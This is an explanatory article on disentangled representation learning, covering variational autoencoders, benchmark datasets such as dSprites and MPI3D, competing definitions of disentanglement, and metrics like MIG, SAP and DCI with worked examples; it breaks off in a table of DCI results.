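# Disentangled representation learning and the topological objectives proposed to support it

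## What are latent factors, and how does a model learn them?

Disentangled representation learning is a field of machine learning that aims to turn complicated data, usually images, into short lists of numbers, each standing for one property of the thing in the image, such as its size or position. Most methods rely on statistics, but a smaller group uses topology, the branch of mathematics that studies connected pieces and holes. *Disentanglement Learning via Topology* (Balabin, Voronkova and colleagues, 2023) proposes one of these topological methods, a training method called TopDis.

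### Pixels and factors

A standard example is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a collection of black-and-white pictures that each show a single white shape, called a sprite. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels, so a computer stores it as 4,096 numbers. But five values determine it completely: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), one of six sizes, one of 40 angles, one of 32 horizontal positions and one of 32 vertical positions.

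The five properties are the factors of variation, or factors for short. They are latent, which means hidden, because no single pixel records any of them. Moving the sprite to the right changes many pixels but only one factor.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) set out an assumption that most of the field shares. They assume that some process first draws values for a few factors, then produces an observation from those values. A learning method has to infer the factors from the observations. The assumption is true of dSprites, because a program drew the images that way, but it is only a working assumption for street photographs, where nobody has a list of the factors.

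### Encoder and decoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes an image and computes a code, or representation, which is a short list of numbers (ten in the experiments of Balabin and colleagues). The decoder takes the code and computes an image. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's output resembles the encoder's input. Because ten numbers must represent an image of 4,096 pixels, the networks rely on regularities in the images, and in dSprites these regularities come from the five factors.

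Each coordinate of the code is a latent, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space. The literature also uses "latent" for the hidden factors, which is confusing because factors are properties of the data, while the coordinates are numbers inside a model. A coordinate may depend on one factor, several, or none.

Two quantities from information theory help compare latents with factors. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable's value, $H(v) = -\sum p(v)\log_2 p(v)$ in bits. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally frequent values, so its entropy is 5 bits. Shape, with three values, has about 1.6 bits, and the five factors together have about 19.5. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, $I(z;v) = H(v) - H(v \mid z)$. A latent that gives the horizontal position exactly has 5 bits of mutual information with that factor,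 and a latent unrelated to it has none. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) bases a score for codes on mutual information.

A code can contain all 19.5 bits and reconstruct the pictures well, yet still spread the horizontal position over every coordinate. Disentanglement concerns how the information is distributed among the coordinates, which the amount of information does not determine.

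### The variational autoencoder

Most methods for separating factors start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder does not compute one fixed code for an image. For each latent it computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

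where $\varepsilon$ is noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). With the draw in this form the randomness sits in $\varepsilon$, outside the networks, so the training procedure can still work out how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would change the result. After training, as Locatello and colleagues note, researchers usually discard the noise and take the means as the representation.

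The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two parts. For an image $x$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder computes for $x$, and $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given a code. The prior, $p(z)$, is the distribution that the codes should resemble. In the usual VAE, the latents are independent under the prior, and each has a standard normal distribution.

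The expectation, with its minus sign, is the reconstruction error. For black-and-white pictures, the decoder computes the probability that each pixel is white, and the error is large where it gives the true colour a low probability. To keep this error low, the code must contain enough information to redraw the image. If the code omitted the sprite's vertical position, for example, the decoder could not reliably draw the sprite at the right height.

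The other part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution $q$ lies from another distribution $p$ as the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the normal distributions of a VAE, the KL term has a simple form that adds up over the latents:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right).$$

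A latent with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the loss, but it is pure noise and carries no information. If the encoder instead gives an image a more precise value, with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that latent adds about 3.8 to the loss. Training will settle on a precise value only where it lowers the reconstruction error by more than the amount it adds.

A good model needs both the KL term and the reconstruction error. If training minimised only the KL term, the encoder would give every image the same distribution of codes. With only the reconstruction error, the encoder could shrink its noise to almost nothing and scatter the codes widely, leaving gaps where the decoder had no training. The KL term keeps the codes near the centre and lets neighbouring ones overlap, so a code between two familiar ones usually decodes to a plausible image.

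Kingma and Welling did not arrive at this loss by trial and error. The natural aim for a model of data is to assign the data a high probability $p(x)$, but with neural networks that calculation requires an intractable integral over all possible codes. They showed that

$$\log p(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) - \mathcal{L}(x),$$

where $p(z\mid x)$ is the true distribution of codes behind the image. A KL divergence is never negative, so $-\mathcal{L}(x)$ can never exceed $\log p(x)$. Every reduction of the loss therefore raises a floor under the probability of the data, and the floor is something a computer can estimate from small batches of images.

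This derivation does not include the factors, and nothing in the loss requires one latent to follow only the horizontal position. Balabin and colleagues state that a VAE alone cannot achieve disentanglement. Much of the work in the field consists of changes to the loss that might fix this.

### Latent traversals

Researchers usually find out what a latent does with a latent traversal. They encode one image, change one latent in small steps while keeping the others fixed, and decode the code at each step, which produces a row of images for each latent. A range from −3 to 3 covers nearly all of a standard normal distribution.

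In a good traversal on dSprites, the sprite slides from left to right and keeps its shape, size, angle and height, while in a bad one it also turns. Balabin and colleagues observed this mixture of rotation and shift with FactorVAE, a VAE with an extra penalty for statistical dependence among the latents. A row in which nothing changes is not necessarily a fault. A model with ten latents and five factors may well have spare latents, and one that stays at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the KL term.

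The same test takes more care with faces. *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015) gives an early example, in which changing the lighting latent of a computer-generated face, with all the others held constant, produced the same face under different light. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016), a later account of that network, describes the intended control as changing one latent while the other 199 stay fixed. Failures tend to involve properties that a viewer may not be watching. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (2020) reports traversals of InfoGAN, an image generator that learns in competition with a second network, in which the face started or stopped smiling as the head turned. Another InfoGAN latent combined the smile with the vertical angle of view. In a FactorVAE traversal from the same paper, the skin texture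 changed somewhat along with the smile.

Traversals are easy to understand, but they are weak evidence because viewers judge them by eye, each row begins from one image, and papers often print only a selection. For example, Balabin and colleagues plotted the latents that caused the most visible changes. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the uncertainty about which methods separate factors to weak qualitative evaluation. A smooth traversal may also hide a defect in the encoder, since it mainly tests the decoder. When *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* compared the encoder's values with the true horizontal angle of the face, the plot had a break at 0°, where the face looks straight ahead.

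### Why researchers wanted separate factors

If each latent follows one factor, a person can read the code, knowing for example that the third number is the size. A designer can edit one property, such as the lighting of a portrait, without changing the rest. The same code might also serve for other tasks with fewer labelled examples, because a new task often depends on only a few of the factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still gives similar reasons, with examples from image editing, control of text style and transfer between robot tasks. Researchers hoped for these benefits before they had evidence of them, and Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that fewer labelled examples are needed.

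### The test datasets

To check whether a latent follows a factor, researchers have to know the factor's true value for each image, so they have relied mostly on datasets in which someone chose the values in advance.

| Dataset | Factors, with the number of values of each | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
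| 3D Shapes | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 |
| 3D Faces | identity (50), azimuth (21), elevation (11), lighting (11) | 127,050 |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two joints of a robot arm (40 each) | 1,036,800 |
| CelebA | no complete list; 40 yes/no attributes | unknown |

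The documentation of dSprites lists colour as a sixth factor, but the sprite is always white, so only five factors vary. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) introduced coloured scenes of one solid object in a room, with ten hues each for the floor, the wall and the object. The 3D Faces images come from a three-dimensional face model that Paysan and colleagues published in 2009. Azimuth is the horizontal angle of view, and elevation is the vertical angle. Researchers sometimes score fewer factors than the table lists. Chen and colleagues treated sprite shape and face identity as noise, which left four factors to score in dSprites and three in 3D Faces.

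*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal et al., 2019) introduced MPI3D, a dataset that includes photographs of real objects. Gondal and colleagues mounted 3D-printed objects on a robot arm inside a closed, evenly lit box and photographed every combination of the seven factors. They took care that no object's axis of symmetry lined up with a joint of the arm, since otherwise the arm could turn without visibly changing the object. They also made two computer renderings of each scene, one realistic and one deliberately simple.

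The three versions of MPI3D let researchers test directly how well success on artificial images carries over to real ones. Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models, using six methods, and found that codes learned from rendered images separated the factors rather poorly in the photographs. The choice of method and settings transferred better. Settings that did best on the simple renderings beat a random choice on real images 78% of the time, compared with 72% for settings from the realistic renderings. High scores on dSprites or 3D Shapes may therefore help in choosing a method for photographs, but they don't guarantee that the method will separate the factors there. Researchers still report results on artificial images. For example, Chi and colleagues tested their 2026 method on 3D Shapes and the simple version of MPI3D.

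In the four datasets with known factors, every combination of values is equally frequent, so the factors are statistically independent by design. A red object in 3D Shapes is no more likely to stand on a red floor than on a green one. Balabin and colleagues point out that real-world factors are typically correlated, which makes the standard tests easier than real data for any method that looks for independent causes.

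CelebA is the usual test on photographs taken outside the laboratory. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues (2014) assembled its attribute labels for research on recognising faces and their features. According to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the collection contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people from the internet, with 40 yes/no labels for each picture and wide variation in pose and background. The labels cover only the attributes that somebody chose to mark, so they are not enough to redraw a photograph in the way that five numbers are enough to redraw a sprite. They also can't be used to score a latent that follows an unlabelled property. Gondal and colleagues therefore consider CelebA suitable only for qualitative evaluation, which in practice means looking at traversals.

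## What does it mean for a representation to be disentangled?

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues noted this in 2020, as did Ravelonanosy, Menkovski and Portegies in *Topological degree as a discrete diagnostic for disentanglement* (2024). Definitions differ on whether the latents must be statistically independent, whether a factor may occupy several latents, and what counts as a factor, so a representation can satisfy one definition and fail another.

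### One factor, one latent

Most papers start from an informal idea in a 2013 review of representation learning by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. As Locatello and colleagues put it, a disentangled representation separates the distinct, informative factors in the data, so a change in one factor should change one latent. For example, if a model encodes dSprites images with ten latents, moving a sprite to the right should change one latent and leave the other nine the same.

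Taken literally, this rule is too weak. Suppose a code numbers the columns and rows of dSprites from 0 to 31 and stores both positions in a single latent, as 32 × column + row. A sprite in column 5 and row 7 gets the value 167. Moving the sprite horizontally or vertically changes only this latent, so each factor changes exactly one latent even though that latent mixes two factors. The rule must also require that different factors change different latents.

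The rule is that changing one factor should change only one latent. A latent traversal works in the opposite direction, changing one latent to see which factors change. If two latents both follow the sprite's size, the code breaks the rule, because a larger sprite changes both. But in a traversal, each of those latents may affect only size.

### Statistical independence

Another way to define disentanglement is to require that the latents be statistically independent, so that knowing one is no help in predicting the others:

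$$p(z_1,\dots,z_d) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i).$$

Independence is an attractive condition because a computer can estimate it from the codes without knowing the factors. Many training methods therefore penalise total correlation, which measures how far the latents are from independence. However, independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for disentanglement.

Independent latents can mix factors. Let $a$ and $b$ be two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution, and let the code be

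$$z_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both latents again have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is zero, which for jointly normal variables implies independence. Yet both change whenever either factor changes. The code has rotated the factors by 45°, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged because it is circularly symmetric. Locatello and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for two or more independent factors with any probability density. Infinitely many invertible transformations mix the factors into new variables that have exactly the same joint distribution, while each new variable depends on every factor almost everywhere.

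Latents that separate the factors properly can also be dependent. Taller adults tend to be heavier, so a code that gives each person's height in one latent and weight in another has correlated latents. Suppose that $h$ and $w$ are height and weight on a standard normal scale, jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. One independent pair of latents is

$$z_1 = h, \qquad z_2 = \frac{w - 0.6h}{0.8}.$$

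The second latent is now weight relative to height, and it falls if a person grows taller without gaining weight. Making the latents independent has mixed two factors that the original code kept separate. No code with independent latents can avoid this when the factors are correlated, because a latent that determines height and a latent that determines weight must be dependent.

### Three separate properties

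Eastwood and Williams (2018) divided the idea into disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Disentanglement in this narrow sense means that each latent encodes at most one factor. Completeness means that each factor is encoded in only one latent, and informativeness means that the factors can be recovered from the code. Other authors call these properties modularity, compactness and explicitness, respectively.

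Some small codes for a sprite's column $x$ and row $y$ show that the properties can come apart.

| Code | Each latent carries at most one factor | Each factor sits in one latent | Both factors can be read off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x,\ y)$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $(x,\ y,\ y)$ | yes | no | yes |
| $(32x+y)$ | no | yes | yes, by division with remainder |
| $(x+y,\ x-y)$ | no | no | yes |
| $(x)$ | yes | no, $y$ is missing | no |

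Researchers do not value the three properties equally. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) compared earlier work and found agreement that each latent should carry at most one factor, and general agreement that the code should contain information about all the factors. But some methods and scores allowed a factor to spread over several latents, though most of the recent ones at the time did not. Researchers also disagree about how easy the factors should be to read from the code. Some scores reward codes from which a linear formula can recover the factors, although most models are not trained for this. The code $32x+y$ would do badly on such a score, since no linear formula extracts the row from it.

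### Symmetries

All three properties presuppose a list of factors. Higgins and colleagues tried to replace the list with something more basic: the transformations that change one aspect of the world and leave the rest alone. Physicists call these symmetries. For example, moving an apple from a table to a bag changes its position but not its colour or identity.

Their main example is a single object on a grid of $N \times N$ squares. The object can move one square left, right, up or down, and its colour can change to a neighbouring hue on a circle of $N$ hues. The edges wrap around, so an object that steps off the right side reappears on the left. The world has $N^3$ states, one for each combination of column, row and hue.

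The moves form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the result of carrying out any two in succession. Groups also require associativity, which transformations always satisfy. A group action is the rule that gives the new state for each transformation and starting state. Doing nothing must leave the state unchanged, and two successive moves must have the same effect as the single move that combines them.

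This group splits into three subgroups: the horizontal moves $G_x$, the vertical moves $G_y$ and the colour changes $G_c$. Every transformation combines one element from each, and the order does not matter, because stepping right and then changing colour gives the same state as changing colour first. This makes $G$ the direct product of the three subgroups, $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$.

Let $f$ be the whole path from a state of the world $w$, through the image, to the code. Higgins and colleagues count the code as disentangled with respect to the chosen split if it meets three conditions:

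- The group also acts on the codes.
- The map is equivariant, which means that $f(g\cdot w) = g\cdot f(w)$ for every transformation $g$ and state $w$. Moving the object and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the matching change to the code.
- The code divides into parts, one for each subgroup. In the words of *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), applying a subgroup leaves all the parts "unchanged but the one corresponding" to it.

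If every state has its own code, the first two conditions can always be met, because one can define the action on codes by decoding to the state, moving the object and encoding again. The division into parts is then almost the only real constraint in the definition. If two states share a code, perhaps because one object hides another, this method can fail because the same move may take the shared code to two different codes.

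For the grid, a suitable code places each property on a circle. The column $x$ becomes the pair

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{N},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{N}\right),$$

and the row and the hue get pairs of their own, which makes six latents. On a grid with eight columns, a step to the right turns the first pair by 45° and leaves the other two pairs alone. Eight steps make a full turn and bring the object back to where it began, so the code also reproduces the wrap-around.

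This code meets a stricter, linear version of the definition as well, in which each transformation must act on the code as multiplication by a matrix. For a step to the right, the matrix acting on the first pair is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi}{N}.$$

Higgins and colleagues expect linear codes to help a system predict the effects of its own moves, because it would only have to learn one matrix for each kind of move. Later papers abbreviate linear symmetry-based disentanglement to LSBD, and *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) made the condition a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing.

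Higgins and colleagues trained a VAE variant called CCI-VAE on pictures of such a grid world, with shades of grey for the colours. The model learned one latent for each property, roughly proportional to the column, row or shade, rather than the circular code. This separated the properties but lost the wrap-around. In a code of this kind, most steps to the right raise the latent by a fixed amount, but the step across the edge has to return it to the bottom of its range, and no single matrix can do both. Higgins and colleagues still considered the result an acceptable approximation to the general definition, though not to the linear one.

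The symmetry definition differs from the older ideas in two ways. First, it lets a factor occupy several latents, as the column does in the circular code, so a code can be disentangled without being complete in the sense of Eastwood and Williams. Second, it rules out some factors that look separate, such as a solid object's rotations about three axes. The result of two quarter turns about different axes depends on their order, so these rotations do not form a direct product and must all share one part of the code. Orientation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

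### Transformations that do not always apply

Balabin and colleagues adapted the symmetry definition for TopDis because objects that move past one edge of a real picture don't reappear at the opposite edge. They use images of a coloured disk as their example. If an image is 64 pixels wide and the disk has a radius of 5, the disk's centre must lie between 5 and 59 pixels from the left edge. A shift of 10 pixels to the right is then possible only for disks whose centre is at 49 or less, since any other disk would cross the edge, but a change of hue is possible for every disk.

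A structure in which each transformation has its own set of points to act on is called a groupoid. The usual definition has a separate "do nothing" element for each object, while Balabin and colleagues use a single one for the whole structure. This difference does not affect the disk example.

Their version keeps the equivariance condition but assigns each family of transformations to exactly one latent, where Higgins and colleagues allowed a group of latents. The transformations must also preserve the normal distribution of that latent. They therefore move each value up or down by a fixed share of the distribution, because adding a constant to every value would shift the whole distribution. If the share is one eighth, a value of 0 moves up to about 0.32 and a value of 1 moves up to about 1.83. A value above about 1.15 is in the top eighth and cannot move up, just as a disk near the edge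 cannot move further right.

These shifts bring statistical independence back into the definition. Balabin and colleagues proved that the shifts along every latent preserve the distribution of whole codes exactly when the latents are independent. In the disk example, they require the symmetries to preserve the distribution of the data, which works because position and colour are independent. It would not work with height and weight, because shifting weight alone would produce too many people who are heavy for their height, even if the code separated the two factors perfectly. The definition therefore fits correlated data badly, although the TopDis loss contains no explicit penalty for dependence.

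Balabin and colleagues also allow transformations whose order matters slightly, as long as the difference between the two orders shrinks quickly as the transformations get smaller. Swapping the order of two quarter turns about different axes changes the result considerably, but swapping two 1° turns changes it by only about 0.02°. This condition excludes very little, because smooth transformations in general behave this way when they are small.

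### Who chooses the factors?

Like a list of factors, the symmetry definition requires a choice, because the same group can often be split into subgroups in several ways. For example, the moves on the grid can be split into column, row and colour changes, or into just position and colour changes. A code that mixes column and row in its position part is disentangled with respect to the two-part split but entangled with respect to the three-part one.

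Other splits are less intuitive. If there are as many hues as columns, the moves in one subgroup could step right and advance the hue by the same amount, while those in another advance only the hue. The code $(x,\ c-x)$, where $c$ is the hue and the subtraction wraps around, is then formally disentangled, even though its second latent mixes colour with position. A single factor can also split. On a grid with six columns, whether a column's number is odd or even and its remainder after division by 3 together identify the column, so the horizontal moves split into two smaller subgroups. Higgins and colleagues mistakenly use four columns as their example of this, but the sizes of the smaller subgroups must have no common divisor greater than 1.

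Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that such splits exist and call the split into position and colour the natural one. They assume that the structure of the world determines a natural split and suggest that a system could discover it by acting. Gravity, for instance, distinguishes vertical from horizontal movement. They leave the method for finding the natural split to future work, so their definition includes no test of whether a split is natural.

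*Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* (Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point in geometric terms. Two models can produce exactly the same set of images even if one model's coordinates follow the factors and the other's mix them. The set may also have several valid systems of factors. Disentanglement is therefore a property of the coordinates, and the images alone do not determine which coordinates are right.

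A colour, for example, can be described with three numbers in more than one way. A screen uses amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, while a designer may prefer to adjust hue, saturation and lightness. Lowering only the red value of a light pink, (255, 128, 128), to 128 turns it into a medium grey, which reduces both the saturation and the lightness and leaves the hue undefined. Conversely, raising only the lightness of pure red from 50% to 75% produces the same pink and changes both the green and the blue values.

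A code with one latent each for red, green and blue is therefore perfectly disentangled for an engineer who lists those three as the factors, but entangled for the designer. The 3D Shapes dataset varies colour only by hue and labels hue as a single factor, so by its labels the engineer's code spreads one factor over three latents.

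## How is disentanglement measured?

The usual scores for disentanglement take the list of factors as given. A researcher encodes images with known factor values and computes a number, usually between 0 and 1, from the relation between latents and factors. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, sorted these scores into three families:

- Intervention-based scores hold one factor fixed and check which latents stop varying.
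- Information-based scores estimate the mutual information between each latent and each factor.
- Predictor-based scores train a model to predict the factors from the code and examine which latents it relies on.

Balabin and colleagues evaluated TopDis with four disentanglement metrics: the intervention-based FactorVAE score, the information-based mutual information gap (MIG), and the predictor-based SAP and DCI scores.

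### Holding one factor fixed

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, introduced the FactorVAE score together with the model of that name. If a latent follows only the horizontal position of a sprite, it should stay constant across images that share the same horizontal position. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a factor, fix it at a random value, and draw a batch of images in which all the other factors vary.
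2. Encode the batch and divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so that a latent with a small range has no advantage.
3. Find the latent with the lowest variance. The pair of this latent $d$ and the fixed factor $k$ counts as one vote.
4. Repeat many times and record the number of votes for each pair in a table $V_{dk}$.
5. Assign each latent to the factor for which it has the most votes, then test these assignments on new batches.

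The score is the share of $N$ test batches in which the assignment names the right factor:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[k_n = \arg\max_k V_{d_n k}\big].$$

The number and size of the batches vary between papers. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used 800 batches of 200 images for the votes and another 800 for the test, while Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 batches of 64 for the votes and 5,000 for the test. Random guessing scores $1/K$ for $K$ factors, so a useless code scores about 0.2 on dSprites, which has five factors.

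The FactorVAE score replaced an earlier score introduced with the β-VAE, a VAE with a larger weight on the KL term. The earlier score also held one factor fixed, but it trained a linear classifier to identify that factor from the average differences between pairs of codes. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that scored 100% on dSprites, with shape left out, although it had latents only for size and the two position coordinates. When none of these three latents stayed constant, the classifier could identify orientation as the fixed factor by elimination. The FactorVAE score prevents this because a vote for orientation requires a latent that varies least when orientation is fixed.

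A remaining weakness is that the lowest variance doesn't have to be low in absolute terms. Suppose eight independent factors have the same range, and each latent is a mixture of two neighbouring factors, $z_j = 0.7v_j + 0.3v_{j-1}$. With $v_j$ fixed, $z_j$ keeps about 16% of its variance, the other latent that contains $v_j$ keeps 84%, and the rest keep all of theirs. So $z_j$ nearly always has the lowest variance, and the score is close to 1 even though every latent mixes two factors. Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes of this form and found that intervention-based scores stayed high as the mixing increased. The older β-VAE score was still perfect when the two factors had equal weights.

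### Comparing mutual information

Chen and colleagues considered classifier-based scores ad hoc and too sensitive to their settings, so they proposed MIG, which needs no classifier. For each factor, MIG takes the latent with the most mutual information and subtracts the mutual information of the runner-up. It then divides this gap by the factor's entropy and averages over the $K$ factors:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j_k} I(z_j;v_k)}{H(v_k)},$$

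where $j_k$ is the most informative latent for factor $k$. For example, if one latent has 4.5 of the 5 bits about horizontal position in dSprites and the next best has 0.5, this factor contributes $(4.5-0.5)/5 = 0.8$.

Without the subtraction, the score would not reflect two faults. In a rotated code, several latents each contain a fair amount of information about the same factor, and in a redundant code, two latents contain the same information. The gap is small in both cases.

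But MIG doesn't penalize a latent for encoding several factors. The code from the previous section that stores both positions in one latent, as 32 × column + row, has a MIG of exactly 1 for the two positions if the other latents carry no information, because that one latent has all 5 bits about each position. *FAVAE* (2019) reports the same problem in practice. On a simple dataset of movements, a large weight on the KL term gathered all the factors in one latent and MIG became large, so the experiments had to exclude such cases.

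### Predicting the factors

Separated Attribute Predictability, or SAP, applies the same idea of a gap to prediction. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed it as a closer match to what people see in a decoder's images. For a continuous factor, the entry $S_{jk}$ is the $R^2$ of a linear regression from latent $j$ alone, which is the share of the factor's variance that a straight line explains. For a categorical factor, it is the accuracy of a classifier. SAP is the average gap between the best and second-best latent:

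$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_{j_k k} - \max_{j\neq j_k} S_{jk}\big).$$

A small gap can mean that two latents both predict the factor well or that no latent does.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, the three properties from the previous section. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) gave each property its own score. The method trains one predictor per factor on the whole code and measures how important each latent is to each prediction. With lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, the importance $R_{jk}$ is the absolute value of the weight. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split the data on that latent.

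For the disentanglement score, each latent's importances become shares that add up to 1, $P_{jk} = R_{jk}/\sum_{k'}R_{jk'}$. The score of a latent is 1 minus the entropy of its shares:

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}.$$

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that weights each latent by its share of the total importance, so unused latents hardly count. Completeness is calculated the same way for each factor across the latents. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors from the latents, so lower is better, though later papers often convert it into a score where higher is better.

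### A worked example

MIG, SAP and DCI all begin with a table that has one row per latent and one column per factor, then reduce it to a single number. The two stages are easier to separate if the same table serves for MIG and DCI. Suppose three latents have these values for factors A and B:

| Latent | A | B | Share of A in the row | Share of B in the row | $D_j$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
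| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

If the values are normalised mutual information, the gap is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 in column A and 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 in column B. MIG is the mean of these gaps, 0.40. If the same values are importances, DCI disentanglement is about 0.56, the weighted average of the three $D_j$.

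The scores differ because latents 2 and 3 both mainly encode factor B. Spreading a factor over two latents lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each latent (a row of the table) encodes mostly one factor. If latent 3's value for B fell from 0.50 to 0, MIG would rise from 0.40 to 0.625, while DCI disentanglement would only rise from 0.56 to 0.57. If instead latent 1 had the values (0.80, 0.60) and the other two latents carried no information about either factor, MIG would be 0.70 and DCI disentanglement about 0.01. The DCI score that corresponds to MIG is completeness, which is about 0.37 for the original table.

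### How far do the scores agree?

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues compared six disentanglement scores on more than 12,000 models across seven datasets in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). On dSprites and two of its variants, five of the six scores ranked the models similarly, but on the other datasets they agreed only mildly. The FactorVAE score agreed closely with the older β-VAE score, as did MIG with DCI disentanglement.

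The exception was Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score, which is meant to test whether each latent follows a single factor. For each latent, it divides the smaller mutual information values by the largest, squares the ratios, and subtracts them from 1. Squaring brings small ratios close to zero, so the worked table gets 0.99. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too optimistic in most of their experiments.

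The close agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, since they measure different properties. Locatello and colleagues investigated it in their larger 2020 study by applying the final step of each score to the same table, as in the worked example. MIG and SAP then agreed strongly with DCI completeness, and less with DCI disentanglement. Part of the original agreement therefore came from how each score estimates its table. Another reason for it was that few of the trained models spread a single factor over several latents without mixing in others. The two kinds of score tend to agree when each latent matches one factor, or when all the factors are mixed across all the latents.

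Metrics that rank models similarly on average can still rank particular models differently. Two models trained on 3D Shapes looked about equally disentangled in latent traversals, but the first had the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) and the second had the higher DCI disentanglement score (0.94 versus 0.77). The FactorVAE score can also differ widely from the other metrics. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a deliberately entangled code scores 0.83 on the FactorVAE metric, but 0.18 on MIG and 0.28 on DCI disentanglement.

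These conflicts affect which model a researcher would choose. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two datasets, photographs of toys and rendered images of cars, and ranked the models by every score. Many pairs of scores agreed only weakly, and some ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Locatello and colleagues tested whether settings chosen by one score also do well on another. The settings that did best on one score matched or beat a random choice 81.9% of the time when tested on the same score and dataset with a new random start, but 62.1% of the time when tested on a different score.

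### What can go wrong

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that existing scores fail two basic requirements: a high value for every disentangled code and a low value for every entangled one. The code that packs column and row into one latent breaks the second requirement for MIG. Angles break the first, at least under definitions that let a factor occupy several latents. Carbonneau and colleagues scored three ways of encoding an angle θ, using random forests for DCI:

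| Code for each angle | FactorVAE score | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (cos θ, sin θ) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| (θ, θ) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| (θ, θ, θ, θ) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The first row is the circular code recommended under the symmetry definition, and its MIG is zero because the sine and cosine are equally informative. Its SAP of 0.6 results from an arbitrary choice of where the angle starts. If θ runs from 0° to 360°, a linear fit on the sine explains 61% of θ's variance, and one on the cosine explains none. If the range started 45° away, each would explain about 30% and SAP would fall to zero, although the code would be the same. The last two rows show that gap scores can't distinguish two copies of a factor from four, whereas DCI completeness can.

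DCI results can change considerably with the choice of predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested four models, including principal component analysis (PCA), a simple linear method. They used 200,000 rendered images of a teapot, with two angles and three colour values as factors.

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, random forest | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, random forest |
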